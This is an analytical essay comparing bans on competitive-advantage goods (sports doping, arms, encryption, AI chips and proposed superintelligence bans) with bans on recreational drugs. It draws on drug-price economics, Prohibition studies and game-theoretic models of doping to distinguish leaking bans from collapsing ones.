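# Bans on goods that give a competitive advantage, compared with bans on recreational drugs

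## Two kinds of forbidden goods, and what counts as a ban failing

A ban on a good is a rule that forbids people to make, sell, own or use it. People use some banned goods, especially recreational drugs, for pleasure. They use others, such as performance-enhancing drugs in sport, weapons, and technologies with military or commercial value, to gain an advantage over somebody else. Governments, sports bodies and alliances of states have long experience with bans on both kinds of goods.

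That experience is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because legislators are proposing to ban some of it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with that aim in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026).

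Opponents of such proposals often reply that bans do not work, citing whatever bans come to mind. In a typical exchange, a user commenting on *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer called Zed, asked whether a permanent ban on AI research might be better than a pause. Zed answered that global bans fail for Olympic doping, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon), luxury goods entering North Korea, and cocaine and heroin. *The economics of compute export controls*, by Hwang (2026), an economist in the Canadian government, makes a similar comparison but uses more economics. It supports an argument about smuggled AI chips with the examples of American alcohol Prohibition and the South Korean pop music and dramas that young North Koreans get on smuggled USB drives.

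The people in Zed's list want different things, though lists like these group all evasion together. The athlete wants a medal and the government wants a deterrent, while the heroin user wants the drug itself.

A pleasure good is one whose value to the user depends little on whether others have it. An advantage good is one that people value largely because it puts them ahead of rivals or keeps them from falling behind. The hypothesis is that people have stronger reasons to break bans on advantage goods, and that these bans fail in a different way from bans on pleasure goods. This is not obviously true, and there is a respectable case for the reverse.

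### Positional goods

The idea of an advantage good comes from the "positional good", a term the economist Fred Hirsch coined in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch never defined the term crisply, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three highest-ranked applicants, and the number of jobs stays the same when everybody studies for longer.

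Most economists now use a different concept, which comes from Robert Frank of Cornell University. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) describes a choice between living in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 and living in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. Frank then describes a choice between four weeks of vacation when others get six and two weeks when others get one. Most people say they would take the four weeks, even though others would get more. Housing is therefore positional in Frank's sense, and vacation time is not. Because the questions are hypothetical and Frank reports only which answer was more common, we can infer the direction of the effect from them but not its size.

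A critic at the Cato Institute objects that Frank sorts goods inconsistently, since builders can always put up more houses, while courtside seats at a basketball game, which count as leisure, are limited. The objection applies Hirsch's test to Frank's categories. Bans on advantage goods involve both Hirsch's concept and Frank's. The forbidden good is a means to a prize in fixed supply. Any number of sprinters can take a steroid, so the steroid is not scarce in Hirsch's sense, but the gold medal is.

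A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a user has an amount *x* of some good, rivals have *y* on average, and the good is worth

*a*·*x* + *b*·(*x* − *y*)

to the user, where *a* is the weight on having the good at all and *b* the weight on having more than the others. For a pleasure good *b* is close to zero. For an advantage good *b* is large compared with *a*. One more unit is worth *a* + *b* to a user who takes it alone. If everybody takes one more unit, the second term cancels and each gains only *a*. Now let a unit cost *c*, counting money, damage to health and the risk of punishment. Whenever *c* lies between *a* and *a* + *b*, each user does better by taking the good, and all of them do worse when all take it.

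This has the structure of a military arms race, as Frank points out. Two rival countries each divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. A country that falls behind in weapons might lose its independence, which is worse than falling behind in consumption, so both overspend on weapons and neither ends up safer. Frank adds that there would be no race if relative standing mattered equally in both domains, because the appeal of having more weapons than the rival would be offset by the pain of consuming less. A doping athlete likewise hopes to gain rank, and what he gives up, such as long-term health, has a value that mostly doesn't depend on how he compares with others.

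The same structure gives competitors a reason to want a ban, which is the basis of the argument that advantage goods are easier to control. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a reader's summary of a later article by Frank, argues that military quality is almost entirely relative, so an arms control agreement could leave every side better off. Similarly, an athlete gains a good deal when a rival abstains from steroids, and so has a motive to support the rule and to watch whether others keep it, whereas a heroin user gains nothing when a stranger abstains from heroin.

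Zed makes a stronger claim in the other direction, that the incentive to cheat grows as more athletes stay clean. The definition of an advantage good does not imply this, because in the formula above one more unit is worth *a* + *b* whatever the rivals do. Zed's claim holds only if the edge grows as fewer people have it, which depends on how a contest awards prizes for performance.

### Goods that are both

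Few goods fall wholly into one category. A sprinter takes an anabolic steroid to beat other sprinters. A man at a commercial gym may take the same steroid because he likes how it makes him look, though he may also be comparing himself with other men there. Alcohol at home is close to a pure pleasure good, but at a business dinner, a sales manager who would rather stay sober may drink because the client is drinking and a competitor would join in. Encryption is mixed in another way. Someone who encrypts private messages gains when others do so too, because both sender and recipient need the software. An army, however, wants to keep its own orders secret while being able to read the enemy's.

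So the distinction is between motives for use, and it is a matter of degree. Frank says positional goods are also a matter of degree, because people care somewhat about the absolute size of their house and about whether others get longer vacations. A law that bans a specific molecule or piece of software will affect users with both motives, in proportions that can change over time.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the chips and data centers needed to build them, is mixed too. A hospital that reads scans better with a model benefits whether or not other hospitals have one. A company or a defense ministry may want the same model mainly because a rival is about to get it. *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, observes that some races produce something useful, as the race for patents produces inventions.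 In those cases, *a* in the formula is large, and competitors who agree to give up the good lose a substantial benefit.

Smugglers of both kinds of good want money. Hwang's main point, that a wider gap between prices inside and outside a barrier makes it more profitable to get around the barrier, applies to both cocaine and chips. His North Korean example concerns television dramas, which are about as pure a pleasure good as exists. By Hwang's account, the threat of execution has not stopped people from watching them. He doesn't estimate how many watch, but the example shows that some people will take an extreme risk for pleasure. That is enough to rule out the crudest version of the hypothesis, that the desire for advantage is always stronger than the desire for pleasure.

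### Denial controls and mutual limits

Advantage goods come under two different kinds of ban. In a denial control, one side withholds a good from a rival that never agreed to go without it. American export controls on AI chips are the current example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make companies verify that their AI chips remain in authorized locations. It describes the purpose of the policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time. China has not promised to do without the chips, so a Chinese firm that buys a smuggled one is not breaking a promise.

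A mutual limit is a rule under which competitors each give up a good on condition that the others do too. Doping bans and arms control treaties work this way, and so do some arrangements in ordinary life, though the law may treat such an arrangement as a cartel. *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* discusses the case of MIT and eight Ivy League colleges, which had coordinated their financial aid. Without this coordination, each college would have spent its aid money bidding for the students with the best grades, at the expense of those who needed help. The Justice Department sued the colleges in 1991 for conspiring to restrain competition. MIT lost at trial, an appeals court ordered a new trial, and the eventual settlement allowed most of the coordination.

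In a mutual limit, each party complies because the others do, and a violation by one weakens the others' motive to comply. The target of a denial control, by contrast, has every reason to evade it from the start, and its evasion gives the other parties no new reason to want the good. A denial control can fail through smuggling, production by the target itself, or a supplier that sells to the target anyway. Hwang stresses the last of these, because each country that makes chips or chipmaking equipment profits from selling to the restricted market, while the others share the harm to security. A denial control with several suppliers therefore depends on a mutual limit among them.

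This suggests that bans fail in two ways. In a leak, the ban holds for most people while a fairly steady share evade it. In a collapse, violations by some lead the rest to stop complying. Mutual limits are probably more prone to collapse, but that is a guess from theory.

Bans on recreational drugs fit neither description, because they don't involve a rival. The state forbids the drugs to its own citizens to protect them and their neighbors. The Sanders–Casar bill resembles a drug ban in some ways, including by making possession an offense, but for American AI companies it would work as a mutual limit imposed by law. Each would stop knowing that its domestic competitors had to stop too. Companies beyond the reach of American law would be under no such limit. Zed's objection to a voluntary pause is that each firm that stops makes it more rewarding for another to continue, and this applies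 most strongly between American companies and those the law can't reach.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that no one can control (Browne 2026). If nobody could control it, getting it first would put nobody ahead, so Browne is in effect denying that superintelligence is an advantage good. The argument works only on governments that believe the premise, and a government that expects to keep control will see superintelligence as the largest advantage good there has ever been.

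### Five measures of failure

"Bans don't work" can mean several things, and people who use the phrase seldom say which. At least five are worth measuring:

1. How many people evade the ban, compared with how many would use the good if it were legal.
2. What evasion costs those who manage it, in money, delay, quality and risk.
3. What harm the black market does, to its customers and to bystanders.
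4. What substitutes appear, whether the same good from a supplier outside the ban or a different good that does the same job.
5. Whether the rest go on complying once they know that some do not.

Critics usually conclude that a ban has failed once they find people evading it. Kotsko points out in *Every law is unenforceable* that people break every law. He forbids all use of AI in his courses and is sure that he has missed papers written with it. People also commit murder, but few conclude that the law against it has failed.

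A ban can do well on one measure and badly on another. Hwang writes that Prohibition enriched organized crime and cost the government tax revenue. Those are harms of the black market, which are separate from how much Americans drank. Sometimes the same fact is evidence of both success and failure. A high black-market price makes evading the ban expensive, which the authorities want, but it also gives smugglers their profit.

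The measures can give very different results for the same ban, as they do for biological weapons. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing these weapons and kept developing them anyway. Cheating by a superpower is about as bad as evasion gets. Yet the post also notes that no country openly has such a program today, so the other signatories did not treat the Soviet breach as permission to arm openly. This does not rule out secret programs.

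People who disagree about whether efforts to limit nuclear weapons have failed are often using different measures. Zed counts India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, and probably Iran, as failures of the effort to stop proliferation. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* counts about ten nuclear states, far fewer than could have built the weapons, and treats that as a partial success. A user who had written a case study of international nuclear safeguards replied to Zed that specialists still regard the system as a success. Zed concedes that nobody can know how many states would have the bomb without it, but adds that countries under an ally's nuclear protection have little reason to want their own. That is a fair reason not to credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the whole gap between the number of states that could have built the weapons and the number that did. But Zed's list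 of failures mixes two kinds of control. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so for them the system was a denial control. Only North Korea, which joined and later withdrew, abandoned a mutual limit.

### The historical cases

Most of the evidence on how bans work for the two kinds of good comes from five cases. Drug prohibition is the standard case for pleasure goods. Most states forbid the sale and possession of heroin, cocaine and similar drugs outside medicine. Anti-doping rules in sport forbid athletes to use listed substances and are enforced with blood and urine tests. Some critics liken these rules to the war on drugs. They are the most thoroughly policed mutual limit among individuals.

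Cognitive enhancers are drugs that healthy students and workers take in the hope of performing better. They include stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention disorders. For much of the 1990s, the United States imposed a denial control on cryptography by requiring a license to export strong encryption software, which anyone with a computer could copy.

In an arms embargo, states agree not to sell weapons to a particular government or armed group. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also restricted technology, using a common list of items to keep from the Soviet bloc. The buyers targeted by these bans are governments and armies, for whom falling behind can mean what Frank calls "the end of political independence".

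## How bans on recreational drugs fail

A drug ban is supposed to make drugs expensive and hard to find, so that people use less of them. To do this, governments mostly target sellers. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, estimate that the United States spent about $40 billion a year on drug control, about three-quarters of it on enforcement. Most people in prison for drug offenses had helped distribute drugs. Whether enforcement reduces drug use depends on how much it raises prices and how much users cut back in response.

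### Risks and prices

"Risks and Prices", a 1986 paper by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, gives the standard explanation of drug prices. Drug dealers expect extra pay for the risk of prison and the risk that other criminals will rob or shoot them, just as deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work on land because diving is dangerous. Enforcement therefore works much like a tax on sellers, who pass it on to their customers. For example, if the police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers must send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and the users pay for the lost half-kilogram.

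Caulkins and Reuter give this breakdown of the American retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labor | 13% |
| Higher-level labor | about 3% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
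| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

A kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in price between Bogotá and Miami, though a courier firm would carry a kilogram of a legal good over the same route for less than $50. Even the labor costs stem partly from the ban, because dealers dilute and package drugs by hand rather than keep machines that the police might find. The largest share of the price, a third, compensates dealers for the risk of violence. That estimate comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when the cocaine trade attracted many violent young men, so it may be too high for other times and places.

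### Why a smaller market can cost more

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. Suppose a gram of some drug would cost *c* to supply legally. An illegal seller spends a further *A* per gram on avoiding the police, which includes the cost of doing business without courts to enforce contracts. With probability *p* the police catch the seller, confiscate the drugs and impose a penalty worth *F* per gram. If sellers compete and unit costs are constant, the price settles at the cost of getting one gram to a buyer:

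*P* = (*c* + *A* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*)

The division by 1 − *p* accounts for the grams that never arrive. To take invented figures, let *c* be $10, *A* $20, *p* 20% and *F* $100. Each gram shipped costs the seller $10 + $20 + $20. The last $20 is the expected sanction, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Since only four grams in five get through, the price is $62.50, compared with $10 in a legal market. If the government now raises the penalty to $150, the price goes to $75, an increase of 20%. (In the full model sellers also spend more on hiding, which softens the increase a little.)

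The next step is demand. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Becker and colleagues took about −0.5 as the central estimate for illegal drugs, while warning that no reliable estimates existed. At −0.5, a price rise of 20% cuts use by 10%. But 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08, so users now spend 8% more on the drug in total. The model's general formula is

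change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × change in cost,

with both changes in percent. It gives 10% here, because it is exact only for small changes. Whenever the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, stricter enforcement reduces drug use and increases what users spend.

When sellers compete, their revenue only just covers their costs. If users spend 8% more, traffickers' costs must also have risen by 8%, even though they deliver 10% less. The extra money pays for couriers, lookouts, bribes and weapons, and compensates dealers for time in prison. Enforcement can therefore increase the resources used to supply drugs while reducing the amount sold.

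On average, dealers gain nothing from the higher price, but those who escape arrest gain a lot. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who face a 50% chance of a prison term that each would accept for $500,000, so each demands an extra $250,000 to take the risk. Half then go to prison for $250,000 less than they would have accepted, while the rest avoid prison and keep the extra money. Becker and colleagues argue that such profits give traffickers the means to corrupt officials and a motive to kill police officers and competitors.

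They also calculate that, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, enforcing a ban is worthwhile only if a drug's harm to others exceeds twice its value to users, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. They would rather legalize drugs and tax them heavily, since a tax raises the price without forcing the whole trade into hiding. This argument assumes that legalization would not itself make more people want drugs, and they concede that the evidence on this is unclear.

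### How much users respond to price

Newer estimates of the elasticity are larger in magnitude. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 studies and found an average of −0.9. The averages were −0.94 for heroin, −0.84 for cocaine, −0.79 for marijuana and −1.08 for methamphetamine and other amphetamines. At −0.9, a 20% price rise cuts use by 18% and leaves total spending almost unchanged, which removes most of the paradox.

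*Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) pooled 462 estimates of price elasticity, and Payne and colleagues give its overall figure as −0.33. They attribute the difference from their own figure to Gallet's inclusion of studies that measured only whether people used a drug. Price affects whether people use a drug less than it affects how much users buy.

The figure of −0.9 probably overstates the response. Seven of the 35 studies drew on experiments, which typically ask drug users what they would buy at hypothetical prices. The ten estimates from those studies average about −1.4, and the other 34 average about −0.8. People's answers can differ a good deal from their behavior, as *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior* illustrates. After Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen against smugglers, users of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, in the Saudi region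 of Jazan chewed less of it but spent nearly twice as much on it. Their answers about further, hypothetical price rises implied an elasticity of −2.38, at which their spending would fall steeply. Part of this difference may be real, because people who have already absorbed one large price increase may cut back more after the next.

If the price elasticity of demand for drugs is −0.8, the result of Becker and colleagues still holds, but the effect is small. A 20% price rise cuts use by about 16% and raises total spending on drugs by 1% to 4%.

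### Tougher enforcement, lower prices

Enforcement has to raise the price for any of this to matter. In the United States, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity, fell by three-quarters between 1985 and 2005, even though Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high at the end of that period as at the start.

Pollack and Reuter's 2014 review, *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above what they would probably be in a legal market. But it found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up any further. The studies are few and have serious problems. *Une preuve de plus sur l’inefficacité des interventions de réduction de l’offre de drogues* (2014), a commentary on the review from the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network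 of groups that favor drug policy reform, attributes this to a lack of systematic price data and a lack of enforcement changes that happened for unrelated reasons. Tougher enforcement may therefore have had an effect that the studies could not measure. Caulkins and Reuter cite one estimate, by Kuziemko and Levitt, that cocaine prices would have fallen further without tougher enforcement.

One explanation for falling prices is that the drug market grew faster than enforcement. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, each dealer's risk from enforcement falls by half. Something like this may have happened in the early 1980s, when cocaine use was spreading fast. It does not explain the 1990s, when prices drifted down even though the market was shrinking. Falling violence may have helped lower prices then, since dealers would have needed less pay for physical risk.

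Another problem with border enforcement is that it may barely raise retail prices. Suppose that heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram on import and $500,000 at retail, and that better policing raises the import price to $75,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the retail price rises by 5%. If each dealer instead adds a percentage markup, it rises by 50%. Some price data support each version, and the question remains open.

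Supply sometimes breaks down. In Australia in 2001, the price of a gram of pure heroin rose from $750 to $2,250, and overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Two years later the price was still $1,500. Researchers disagree about whether the police caused this shortage. Most shortages elsewhere ended within a year or two, once suppliers had found new routes. Aziani (2026), in an assessment of Reuter's work, writes that lighter enforcement can achieve many of the intended benefits of prohibition.

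### Alcohol Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, though not drinking itself. Nobody recorded bootleggers' sales, so economists have had to infer how much people drank from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

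Other estimates of the effect are smaller. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared liver disease death rates across states and concluded that national Prohibition reduced them by 10–20%. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites Clark Warburton's estimate that Americans bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found that Prohibition reduced drinking modestly at most, and may have increased it. He suggests that Prohibition may not have raised prices much, because bootleggers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply.

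The early drop and the later recovery suggest that a ban can work well until suppliers build an illegal distribution system. This pattern could occur even if drinkers were not competing with one another.

Repealing Prohibition had both good and bad effects on health. After 1933 states, cities and counties ended their own restrictions at different times, so researchers could compare places. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) found that repeal in a city went with an 11.6% fall in the rate of death from accidents other than car accidents, a category that includes poisoning by adulterated alcohol from the black market. But the ban had apparently protected infants. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by the same economists, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7%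 in neighboring dry counties. Together these increases imply about 27,000 additional infant deaths from 1933 to 1939.

### Stronger drugs

Bootleggers had a reason to prefer spirits to beer, because a truckload of whiskey contains far more alcohol and is no harder to hide. A smuggler's risk depends largely on the bulk of the goods, while customers pay for the effect. Bans therefore tend to push smugglers toward more concentrated forms, which critics of drug laws call the "iron law of prohibition". Caulkins and Reuter mention Kleiman's suspicion that successful American action against marijuana, which is bulky, led smugglers to switch to cocaine.

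Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid roughly fifty times as strong as heroin by weight, is the extreme recent case. Chemists can make it without poppies. From about 2013 traffickers mixed it into North American heroin, and later pressed it into counterfeit pills. If smuggling adds $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of any powder, as in the cocaine example, it adds about 68 cents to a 50-milligram dose and a little over one cent to a 1-milligram dose.

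Users would hardly notice that saving in the retail price, since most of the markup comes after import. It matters much more to importers, who also no longer need to buy opium. That fits how the change happened, since many heroin users never asked for fentanyl, and at first many did not know they were taking it. A mixing error of a milligram or two can kill, and at its peak in the early 2020s fentanyl was involved in more than 70,000 American deaths a year. The harm from a ban's failure can therefore grow enormously even if no more people evade the ban.

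However, prohibition alone cannot explain why fentanyl displaced heroin when it did, because heroin had already been illegal in the United States for about ninety years. Cheaper synthesis and a large population already dependent on prescription opioids were also major causes.

In a 2020 review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Hughes, Hulme and Ritter found that higher purity-adjusted drug prices mostly went with less drug-related harm. This supports bans that keep drugs expensive, but less so where suppliers can respond with a drug that is both stronger and cheaper to make.

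### Why buyer and seller stay silent

Drug sales, unlike burglaries, usually go unreported, because the buyer and seller both wanted the sale and have usually both broken the law. A customer who gets diluted heroin can't complain to the police without confessing to a crime, and neither can a dealer robbed by a customer. Dealers also have to rely on trust or threats to collect debts.

Most sales are also hard to see. Reuter and Kleiman observed that few final purchases take place in public, and Caulkins and Reuter cite a household survey in which 89% of marijuana users had last obtained the drug from a friend or relative. The police therefore have to find the crime themselves, with informants, undercover purchases and searches. Reuter and Kleiman did think enforcement had done much better against heroin than against other drugs.

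There are also far more sellers than the police can arrest. An American metropolitan area of a million people might have about 3,300 cocaine retailers, and a large police crackdown arrests a few hundred people. Caulkins and Reuter compare the number of marijuana sellers with the number in state prison and calculate that a seller could expect to work for at least 40 years for each year in prison.

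People who sell in the open are much more likely to be locked up. Street sellers of cocaine and heroin spent about a fifth of their time in jail or prison, according to an earlier estimate that Caulkins and Reuter cite. Residents complain about dealing on their corner, and the police have often driven it out of sight, even where drug use stayed much the same. But these complaints are about the street market, and nobody has a competitor's motive to report private use.

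### Addiction and imitation

The ban on heroin fails only in part, since most people comply with it. In 2007 fewer than one in 200 Americans over the age of 12 said in a household survey that they had used heroin in the past year, although such surveys miss many heavy users. A minority keeps buying it at prices far higher than they would be in a legal market, and much of the harm falls on these buyers and on people in or near the trade.

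Addiction helps to explain why drug use persists under a ban. Caulkins and Reuter cite a government estimate that hard-core users accounted for 84% of American spending on cocaine and 93% of spending on heroin. These users are steady customers because someone in withdrawal wants the drug regardless of what other people take, and may accept a risk of punishment that would deter a less dependent buyer. Dependence can therefore make demand for a recreational drug as strong as demand for any good that gives a competitive advantage.

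Drug use does also depend on other people, because new users usually get their first dose from friends. A new drug can therefore spread like an infection. Caulkins and Reuter describe markets that can settle at either a low or a high level of use. When users are few, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and a modest police effort makes every sale risky. The same effort has less effect once there are many users, because it is spread over many more dealers. In most models, the market tips toward high use once the number of users reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual total.

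Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast by 1995 but not yet in Missouri, where it later became common. Enforcement may have delayed its spread to Missouri, though Caulkins and Reuter say there is almost no direct evidence either way. Countries have rarely shrunk a mass drug market once it was established. China was perhaps the last to do so, when it suppressed opium in the 1950s with a degree of coercion that no democracy would accept.

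A ban that fails in this way can look like a collapse, because violations by some people lead others to stop complying, but the motive is different. Friends who use a drug make it easier to get and more sociable to take, which directly raises its value to the user but doesn't put people who abstain at a disadvantage. Someone who has no wish to take heroin gains no reason to start, even if its use spreads through a whole city.

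## Does a ban make the forbidden advantage worth more?

Steroids can spread through a sport in a way that heroin does not spread through a city, because clean athletes may gain a reason to start once their rivals have. Conversely, if most athletes give steroids up, the few who still take them may gain more. The argument that bans on advantage goods undermine themselves depends on this possibility. Its premises are that the value of an advantage good depends on how many rivals have it, and that a ban changes that number. It follows that a ban changes the reward for evading it.

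The first premise follows from what an advantage good is, and the second is true of any ban that some people obey. But together they show only that the reward changes, and it could fall as well as rise. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, gives an example of each. A whaling ship that ignores a catch limit catches more whales when other ships respect the limit. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse are in the opposite position, because each new contributor lowers the cost of joining for the rest.

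### The prisoner's dilemma of doping

Economists usually model doping as a prisoner's dilemma. As in Frank's arms race, each competitor does better by taking the good, but all do worse when all take it. *Lance Armstrong and the Prisoners' Dilemma of Doping in Professional Sports* (Schneier, 2012) illustrates this with two athletes who each decide whether to dope.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100, and the health risk and expected sanction from doping together subtract 30 from that. Alice and Bob are equally good, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one.

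| | Bob stays clean | Bob dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays clean | 50 each | Alice 0, Bob 70 |
| Alice dopes | Alice 70, Bob 0 | 20 each |

Each athlete does better by doping, whatever the other does, so both dope and get 20, although both would have got 50 if neither had doped. In *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (2023), the Norwegian economist Kjetil Haugen restates his 2004 version of this model, in which the dilemma arises whenever the prize is more than twice the expected cost of doping. In this example, an expected cost above 50 would keep both athletes clean.

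Doping raises Alice's expected winnings by 50 whatever Bob does, from 50 to 100 if he is clean and from 0 to 50 if he dopes. With a weaker drug the gain is smaller, but it still doesn't depend on whether Bob dopes. If a doped athlete beats a clean one with probability *q*, doping raises Alice's chance of winning from ½ to *q* against a clean Bob and from 1 − *q* to ½ against a doped Bob, an increase of *q* − ½ in both cases. So when two athletes are equal, a ban that keeps one clean does not change what doping is worth to the other, and we can't use this model to tell whether bans make evasion more rewarding.

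### Ten athletes and one prize

In another example with invented figures, ten equally good athletes compete for a prize of 100. Each has a weight of 1 if clean and 5 if doped, and his chance of winning is his weight divided by the total weight of all ten.

| Rivals who dope | Chance of winning if clean | Chance of winning if doped | Gain from doping, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 35.7% | 25.7 |
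| 1 | 7.1% | 27.8% | 20.6 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.2 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 19.2% | 14.7 |
| 9 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 7.8 |

Doping is worth more than three times as much when all the rivals are clean as when they all dope. If the sanction and the health risk together amount to a loss of 15, exactly three athletes dope. Each of them has two doped rivals and gains 17.2 from doping, but a fourth doper would gain only 14.7.

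If stricter enforcement raises the cost to 20, only two dope, and each gains 20.6 before costs. The ban has made the forbidden advantage worth more, as the argument predicts, but it has also reduced doping. Each doper's net gain falls from 2.2 to 0.6. This is less than the increase of 5 in the cost, because each doper has one fewer doped rival. The higher reward weakens the effect of the ban but doesn't reverse it. Doping stops entirely only when the cost exceeds 25.7.

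This is a leak, since most athletes comply but a steady minority does not. Drug bans leak too, but because the people who keep buying heroin at a high price mostly want it more than others do. In the contest, all ten athletes are alike, and some dope because the others don't. If the authorities ban the three dopers for life and three new athletes replace them, three of the ten will again dope. In this respect, a doper is more like a drug dealer, whose arrest leaves an opening for someone else, than like a drug user.

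The reward for breaking a ban may or may not rise as rivals comply, depending on how the contest distributes its prizes. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, modeled contests among any number of equally able athletes in which those who dope always beat those who don't. They proved that if prizes fall by the same amount from each place to the next, either everybody dopes or nobody does. With ten athletes and prizes of this kind, doping improves an athlete's position by an average of four and a half places, so it is worth the same however many others dope.

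Other prize structures can lead some athletes to dope and others not to. If the winner takes a prize of 100 and the rest get nothing, this happens whenever the cost of doping is between 10 and 90. The range narrows to between 33 and 67 with three athletes and disappears with two. Haugen and his colleagues therefore warn against basing anti-doping policy on two-player models.

In the economics doctoral thesis *Doping in Sport*, Leadbetter (2020) finds that, with enough competitors, the number of dopers in a winner-takes-all contest depends only on the prize and the cost of doping. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 15, six competitors would dope whether the field had ten people or a hundred.

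### When falling behind is costly

So far, a clean athlete who loses to a doped one has lost only the prize. Suppose he also risks losing his contract or his place on the team, so that staying clean brings an extra loss of 40 times the share of rivals who dope. Suppose also that doping costs 30. Doping now both improves his chance of winning the prize and protects him from this extra loss.

Doping is worth 25.7 to an athlete if none of his nine rivals dope, which is less than it costs, and 47.8 if they all do, which is more. So nobody starts doping in the first case, and nobody stops in the second. An athlete with three doped rivals still stays clean, because doping would bring him only 28.0. If a fourth rival dopes, the value rises to 30.6 and he starts doping too. This makes doping more valuable to the remaining clean athletes, who follow. Once everyone dopes, each athlete is left with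 −20, compared with 10 if everyone had stayed clean.

Anyone who could leave the sport without loss would do so rather than accept −20, so a collapse this severe requires competitors who can't easily leave, such as a cyclist with no other trade or a state with a hostile neighbor. If competitors can leave, sanctions may affect who competes. Leadbetter worries that the young athletes who most dislike doping will be the first to choose another career.

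A ban's history matters more when the ban can collapse. In the example, any cost above 25.7 keeps a clean sport clean, but once everybody dopes, the cost must exceed 47.8 before anyone stops. A brief lapse in enforcement can therefore do lasting damage, and a brief crackdown can do lasting good because each athlete who stops makes doping less valuable to the others. Schelling similarly distinguishes situations in which the better outcome sustains itself once people reach it from those, including the prisoner's dilemma, that need continuing enforcement. A ban that can collapse may need little enforcement as long as everybody expects the others to comply, whereas a leaky ban needs enforcement indefinitely.

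Something like the extra loss of 40 arises whenever a contest punishes the worst competitor instead of rewarding the best. Suppose that nine of ten athletes keep jobs worth 100, the last one loses his job, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one. If nobody else dopes, doping removes a one-in-ten risk of dismissal and is worth 10. If everybody else dopes, a clean athlete is certain to finish last, so doping is worth 90. If doping costs 30, it is again stable for nobody to dope and also stable for everybody to dope. Contests to avoid finishing last can therefore produce collapses, whereas contests for one large prize tend to produce leaks.

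An Olympic final, where gold is worth far more than silver, is closer to the leak. Keeping a job in a professional team is closer to the collapse. Lance Armstrong, who lost seven Tour de France titles for doping, argued that nobody could compete without it. This excuse is self-serving, but an athlete would also say it after a collapse. An arms race between hostile states has the same structure if the state that falls behind risks its independence.

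Many sports combine the two. Leadbetter describes "layers of doping", in which athletes dope when they are near a threshold that matters to them. The best athletes may dope to win gold, while average athletes may dope to make the Olympic team. The second group may include more dopers.

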